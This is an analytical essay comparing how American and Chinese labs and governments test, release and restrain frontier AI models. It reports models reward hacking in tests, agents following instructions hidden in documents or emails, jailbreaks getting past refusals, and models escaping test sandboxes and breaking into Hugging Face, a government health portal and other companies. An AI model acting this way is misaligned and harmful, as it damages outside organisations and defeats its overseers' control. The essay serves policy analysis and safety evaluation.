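In December 2026 the American start-up Gray Swan published independent tests that found large differences among American models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated, or "reward hacked", in 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material the models had to process. Within 15 attacks, Google's best model followed them 2.3% of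 the time, while one of Nvidia's open models did so 94.3% of the time. In these tests the company mattered more than the country, and whether a model was open seems to have mattered too.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has monitored models from 15 developers in several countries since 2025. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that in the first round of monitoring, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards. A fifth of models scored below 60. Models did worse on honesty, with only four above 80 and 30% below 50. Concordia has no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its findings support the high rank of Anthropic and OpenAI in the American index.

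In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen several-fold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### What government testers found

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after its launch but before Moonshot released the weights, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

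ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on average for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

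In the other test, K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

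K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the work was just as offensive but nothing in the request sounded malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

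CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a document or a calendar entry. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for better attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as closed American models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with the safeguards, including any filters, that their developers apply to the public versions. This is a sensible way to compare what someone with bad intentions could use, since they could download GLM-5.2 too. The results are little help in judging Z.ai's own online service, which may have filters that CAISI didn't test.

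Earlier Chinese models did worse. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. If GLM-5.2 is representative, the best Chinese open models became much harder to misuse through prompts within a year.

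CAISI also tests political content, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. Chinese labs can evidently train a model to refuse when the law requires it, so weak refusals on cyberattacks probably reflect priorities more than a lack of skill. Retraining can remove political restrictions, as it can other refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

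CAISI is not an entirely neutral tester, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further than CAISI in a joint report, warning that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, the same would apply to models from any country.

CAISI and UK AISI published enough about their methods for others to repeat much of the work. The Chinese companies have offered little evidence in response. Z.ai reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities, agent hijacking or safeguards. It claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it as well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. Moonshot may have responded through its actions, since Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi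 was curbing cyber offence.

### Do safeguards survive release?

A closed model usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the service around it can filter messages, watch for suspicious activity and ban users. When a lab publishes a model's weights, only the refusal training comes with them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that users with the weights can often easily reverse this training. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

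A user can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. American companies that adapt Kimi or Qwen models may therefore need to retest the safeguards, even if they only wanted shorter answers or better code.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data offers more durable protection, because the model learns less that could be misused. Researchers at EleutherAI and UK AISI reported in 2025 that small models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. Such filtering would be much harder for cyberattacks, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to break software as to write and repair it.

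If a lab discovers a serious weakness in a closed model a month after launch, it can correct the weakness or withdraw the model, which limits the exposure to about a month. If it had released the weights, copies with the weakness would remain in use indefinitely. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, but the open Chinese models have had less published testing than the closed American ones.

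Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. This test is relevant to open weights because attackers can fine-tune the model too.

Meta's record is more troubling. In April, Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. In October, it released open weights for a later version. Meta may have removed the dangerous knowledge or otherwise changed the model first, but any protection that depended on Meta's servers can't have come with the weights. An American company has therefore made the same kind of irreversible choice as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

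Open weights also help defenders, who can run the models privately, and researchers, who need them for some kinds of safety work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Closed models can also be misused. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used deceptive prompts to make Claude carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests.

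### Do safeguards survive distillation?

A student model learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and a lab that wants working code has little reason to keep refusals in the data. Filters and monitoring can't pass to the student because they are not part of the teacher's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

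Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using Claude to clean and prepare training data, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests. Z.ai may have trained the model to refuse them, or the model may have learned to do so from other models' answers. CAISI's results can't show which.

The teacher model's safeguards may also limit what the student learns. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason K3 does so much worse on exploits than in other areas. If American models refuse to write attacks, their answers contain few examples for a student to imitate. This side effect would be useful but temporary, since a lab with a strong base model can also teach these skills through reinforcement learning.

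### Less testing, or less to test?

Chinese labs' thin record may mean that they take safety less seriously, but it may also mean that their models were too far behind to need the same tests. A lab whose model is clearly weaker than ones already on sale could reasonably assume that releasing it adds little danger. In UK AISI's tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. In April 2026, DeepSeek still had none of the ten most capable models on the leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute used to choose companies.

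By mid-2026 this was a weaker excuse. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 in this area but still reported cyber tests as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai did not do this for GLM-5.2, though its cyber ability was about the same.

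Opus 4.6 had been in public use under Anthropic's monitoring for four months without a disaster. Z.ai could cite this as evidence that another model of the same ability was unlikely to cause one, but that monitoring doesn't apply to downloaded weights. Lower prices also let attackers try more often. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

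The argument still has some force at the highest levels of capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. K3 failed to take over a single target in ExploitBench, which is consistent with his estimate.

Chinese labs may also have run tests that they didn't publish. China has the expertise to run them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses frontier risks and proposes ways to reduce them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has tested models since 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two coding models as high risk. In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to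 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Chinese companies have also contributed to work that recommends stricter practices than their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to roll back or shut down the system. Developers lose that option once they publish a model's weights. The report doesn't represent the companies' positions, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts think than of what labs will do.

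Chinese labs began to change their practice in late 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Tencent published a safety evaluation card with Hy4's weights. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of a version of V4. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee didn't depend on the results. Those are good terms by the standards of either country, since the Future of Life Institute found almost no truly independent reviews of American companies' safety tests. But the assessment appeared on 26 November, seven months after DeepSeek first released V4's weights.

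This timing fits the view that Chinese labs would test more once their models became more dangerous. The labs may also have been responding to pressure from the Chinese government, which was drafting export controls on powerful models in the same months.

### The American record

American labs test more and publish more, but their agents have caused the best-documented accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and escaped the test environment.

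Many news reports said that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reject that description because the models were following OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. They blame poor isolation and the decision to reduce the safeguards. If they are right, a test for dangerous capabilities can be a serious risk when run carelessly, so a lab that tests more is not always taking less risk.

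By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents, and Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. A closed model can therefore do harm before its release, when the public doesn't know it exists.

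The problems that Chinese labs have disclosed are less serious. Colville reviewed their technical papers and found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and of some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident at another company. Chinese agents may have been less capable of doing so, or the labs may not have reported such incidents. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

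Even a lab that wants to disclose more may find it difficult. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go to state databases. Counting published incidents would therefore make the labs that disclose the most look the most dangerous.

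## Do the two governments restrain frontier AI differently?

Governments can overrule a lab's decision to release a model, and political theory offers conflicting predictions about which kind of government will do so when a model is dangerous.

Democracies may not restrain frontier AI better than other governments do. Many people expect them to because voters can punish leaders who ignore a danger, courts can enforce safety laws, and journalists can expose what companies and officials hide. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument in *Development as Freedom* (1999), observing that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. But a famine develops in public over months, and a model could do serious harm before voters knew it existed.

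Others expect a centralised state to restrain AI better because it can halt a project without waiting for a legislature or a judge. That power helps only if officials learn of the danger in time, which is harder where people are afraid to report bad news. Leaders must also want to halt the project, and they may not if they see AI as a source of national power.

It may matter more whether anyone can refuse the leader. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictators with few checks on their power started more military conflicts than autocratic leaders who answered to other civilian elites. Those constrained autocracies were about as peaceful as democracies. If AI policy works the same way, concentrated personal power could produce either a sudden halt or a reckless race, depending on who holds it. This could also apply to the United States,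 because presidents can often act alone on national security.

### Chinese rules on content

China's binding rules mainly concern what a model may tell the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion in China and pass a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system. By early 2026 companies had registered 700 models, according to The Express Tribune. The models' answers must respect "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material, visibly and in the file's metadata.

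A 2024 technical standard sets out how the political tests work. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Such thresholds may be good enough for limiting embarrassing political answers, but they would protect poorly against a catastrophe. If a model answered 5% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer.

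The CAC has continued to extend its content rules. In December 2025 it proposed rules for AI companions. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services* lists the content the draft banned, including threats to national security, harm to national honour and encouragement of suicide. The final rules took effect in July 2026. They cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and drop the draft's requirement for a human to take over in a crisis, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

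### Chinese rules on catastrophic risk

China has dealt with catastrophic risk mostly through guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's direction in September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*) and covered the risks of open models in more depth (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A third version followed in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has used these updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law.

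China introduced some firmer rules in 2026. In May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

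China's new ethics rules cover both political and physical dangers. The draft required an extra expert review for models that can mobilise public opinion and for highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. Projects in either group would face a follow-up review at least every six months, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026. A broader AI law is still at the research stage.

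The CAC could in principle use registration to hold back a model for any reason, including a risk of cyberattacks. Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, says Beijing is willing to slow model releases. But there is no well-documented case of the CAC blocking a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. The registration rules also apply only to services for the Chinese public, so a lab can use a dangerous agent internally without registering it.

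### The June order and the state laws

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Lawfare). Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The version he signed on 2 June reduced the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

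Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models". The NSA and other agencies use classified tests of cyber capability to set the threshold, so a model that was good at biology but poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

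The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a permit system with no plausible basis in a statute.

Some states have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it doesn't let officials block a release. New York has passed a similar law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court.

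### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

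The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

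The legal basis was also uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department probably relied on export control law, which lets it require a single company to obtain a licence by sending it a letter. That law clearly covers sending controlled technology abroad, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. Officials have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The government could have tried to classify the models as controlled items, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

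Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety law because it restricts only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using a model their government considered dangerous.

Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He added that his department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos returned only for approved American institutions.

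OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, where Conner works, argues that no single step created a licence, but that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional.

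Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as the liberal Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary approval system in practice. The description seems fair for the strongest models, although a real licence would come with published criteria.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants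 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It also doesn't name a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company could therefore choose an easy test and still comply.

The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to have a board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to tell whether the accord has changed how the companies behave.

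A federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may recommend something stronger. It has 120 days to report to Trump, and under its charter it will reportedly consider whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents.

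### Who can stop a release

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The CAC, for public services in China; the commerce ministry, for exports under the proposed controls | The Commerce Department, for foreign access; the White House, through informal requests |
| Legal basis | Rules on generative AI and export law | Export law, whose reach over online use is disputed; none for informal requests |
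| Publicity | Published rules and drafts, but little explanation of individual decisions | Published orders and accord, but a secret framework and unpublished letters |
| Appeal | Administrative review and lawsuits, in courts under Communist Party control | Independent courts, but limited review of export decisions |

The Chinese process was more open in one respect. The CAC published draft rules on emotional conversations with AI companions, invited comments and then narrowed the rules. In early August, the Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for releasing frontier models, but declined to publish it.

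The American system is still much easier to challenge. Anthropic publicly contradicted the government on the day of the shutdown, and it is fighting a separate Pentagon decision in court. A Chinese lab would take a far greater risk by doing either. But Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary judicial review, so challengers are left mainly with constitutional objections. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

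The fastest known halt of a frontier model in 2026 took place in the United States, so quick action doesn't require a centralised state. The speed had more to do with closed weights than with the form of government. Beijing could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights, however much power it has over the company.

Political content remains the largest difference. Trump has signed an order against "woke AI", but American developers don't have to get their models' political answers approved before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a White House that vets models could use its leverage to restrict speech, as Beijing does. That is a reasonable worry about a secret process, but neither the institute nor the Center for American Progress documents a case of it happening.

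By mid-2026 some observers thought the United States restricted its frontier models more than China did. Zvi replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were equally capable. On this view, a government intervenes more as its models become more capable, so a fair comparison must account for the capability gap.

### Why the rules have moved closer

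The two governments' restraints on frontier AI have become more alike in some ways. Officials in both countries can now delay a powerful model largely at their own discretion, and both governments have asked labs to stop agents from breaking into other systems.

American and Chinese policies moved apart just as the two countries' training methods were becoming more alike. China added loss of control to its framework in September 2024, before its labs had matched OpenAI's o1. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models, and Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. If similar technology were the main influence on the rules, they should have become more alike too.

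New capabilities and incidents explain the timing better. The June order followed Anthropic's April announcement that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. The September accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and despite Trump's repeated claims that warnings about AI were a "hoax" (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). In China, Kimi K3 got around a British test sandbox in August. On 1 September a senior CAC official urged particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Beijing had changed its thinking largely in response to the technology, but had not yet decided what to make of AI safety.

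Similar technology probably contributed indirectly. Chinese labs train agents in much the same way as American ones, so officials in Beijing have good reason to treat an accident at OpenAI as a warning about their own companies. International ideas about AI safety also spread without an accident, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees China's AI Safety and Development Association as evidence that they can gain acceptance in a different political system.

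Rivalry has created pressure both for and against restraint. The loudest public objection to the 90-day review in the May draft was that the United States could lose ground to China. But in September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited the threat from Mythos and an OpenAI model when he called for stronger AI security.

Trump's own choices also had a large effect on American policy, especially its form. Within five months he dropped one order, signed a weaker one and backed a voluntary accord, while his administration shut down Fable and then restored it. Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time. Chinese policy looks steadier from outside, with a new version of the same framework each September. The contrast is some evidence that personal power can make a democracy's AI policy erratic, but outsiders can tell little from it about how much Chinese policy depends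 on Xi, because they can't see most of the arguments inside his government.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first agreement on human control of AI. China had not taken this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

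Xi and Trump sounded further apart when they met at the White House in September 2026. That day Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Xi said the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a US–China AI Dialogue earlier that week, and said Washington had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026)).

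They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

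VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's official news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Unlike Bessent's wording, Xinhua's isn't limited to military uses, but it describes a proposal by Xi rather than a commitment by both leaders.

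Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves an AI's plan in a few seconds counts as involved. Even a precise agreement would cover only military use of AI, leaving each government free to decide which models its companies may train and release.

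## Does a smaller capability gap make both sides take more risk?

American officials often say that the United States can't be more cautious because China is close behind. If labs and governments really reason this way, both sides will become less careful as Chinese models improve. But 2026 estimates of China's lag range from six weeks to eight months.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), using its own methods, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier in April.

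The choice of tests makes a large difference. In July scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and labs can train these skills directly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method also used to score exams. It estimates each model's capability θ together with each benchmark's difficulty b and slope a, so that the expected score is roughly

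1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a good score on a hard benchmark indicates more capability than the same score on an easy one. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Bloomberg compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But scores bunch together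 as models approach a test's maximum. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger.

The gap also changes with every release. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Ahmed reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

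All these figures measure the time since an American model first did as well as the Chinese one does now. The projected gap is longer. Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, if scaling01's trend lines hold. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

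Moonshot's K3 rivalled American models on general benchmarks, but the 35 that Moonshot listed included no cyber tests, so the gap in hacking ability needs its own estimate. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the gap at six to 12 months for the most dangerous capabilities. Axios took K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview, so Amodei's estimate would have been too high if K3 had matched Mythos at hacking. K3 probably didn't, since it failed to take over any target in ExploitBench, though UK AISI and CAISI caution that their overall cyber score for K3 rests on that one benchmark.

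For slightly older models, UK AISI estimates a gap a little shorter than Amodei's. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 70 narrow cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closest in performance to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps.

| Source | Chinese models | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | the best since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
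| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's own set of tests | about 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Clark, citing UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 | cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | LiveBench | 3% of the score |

The best single estimate of the capability gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 is probably six or seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses that range, and it fits most of the broad measures.

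### Similar designs, unequal computing power

Two labs can use nearly the same architecture and still have very different amounts of computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 16 times as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.

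That is a small gap for such a large advantage in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimated that a tenfold advantage should be worth one to two years. ChinaTalk attributes the shorter gap to Chinese labs saving time by following American ones, and estimates that they would otherwise be 13 or 14 months behind.

### The race to the precipice

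In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled mathematically how the size of a lead could affect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

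Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower can let it win. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so this is worth

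s(1 − e)

Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with about that probability, so this is worth almost

s − Δ

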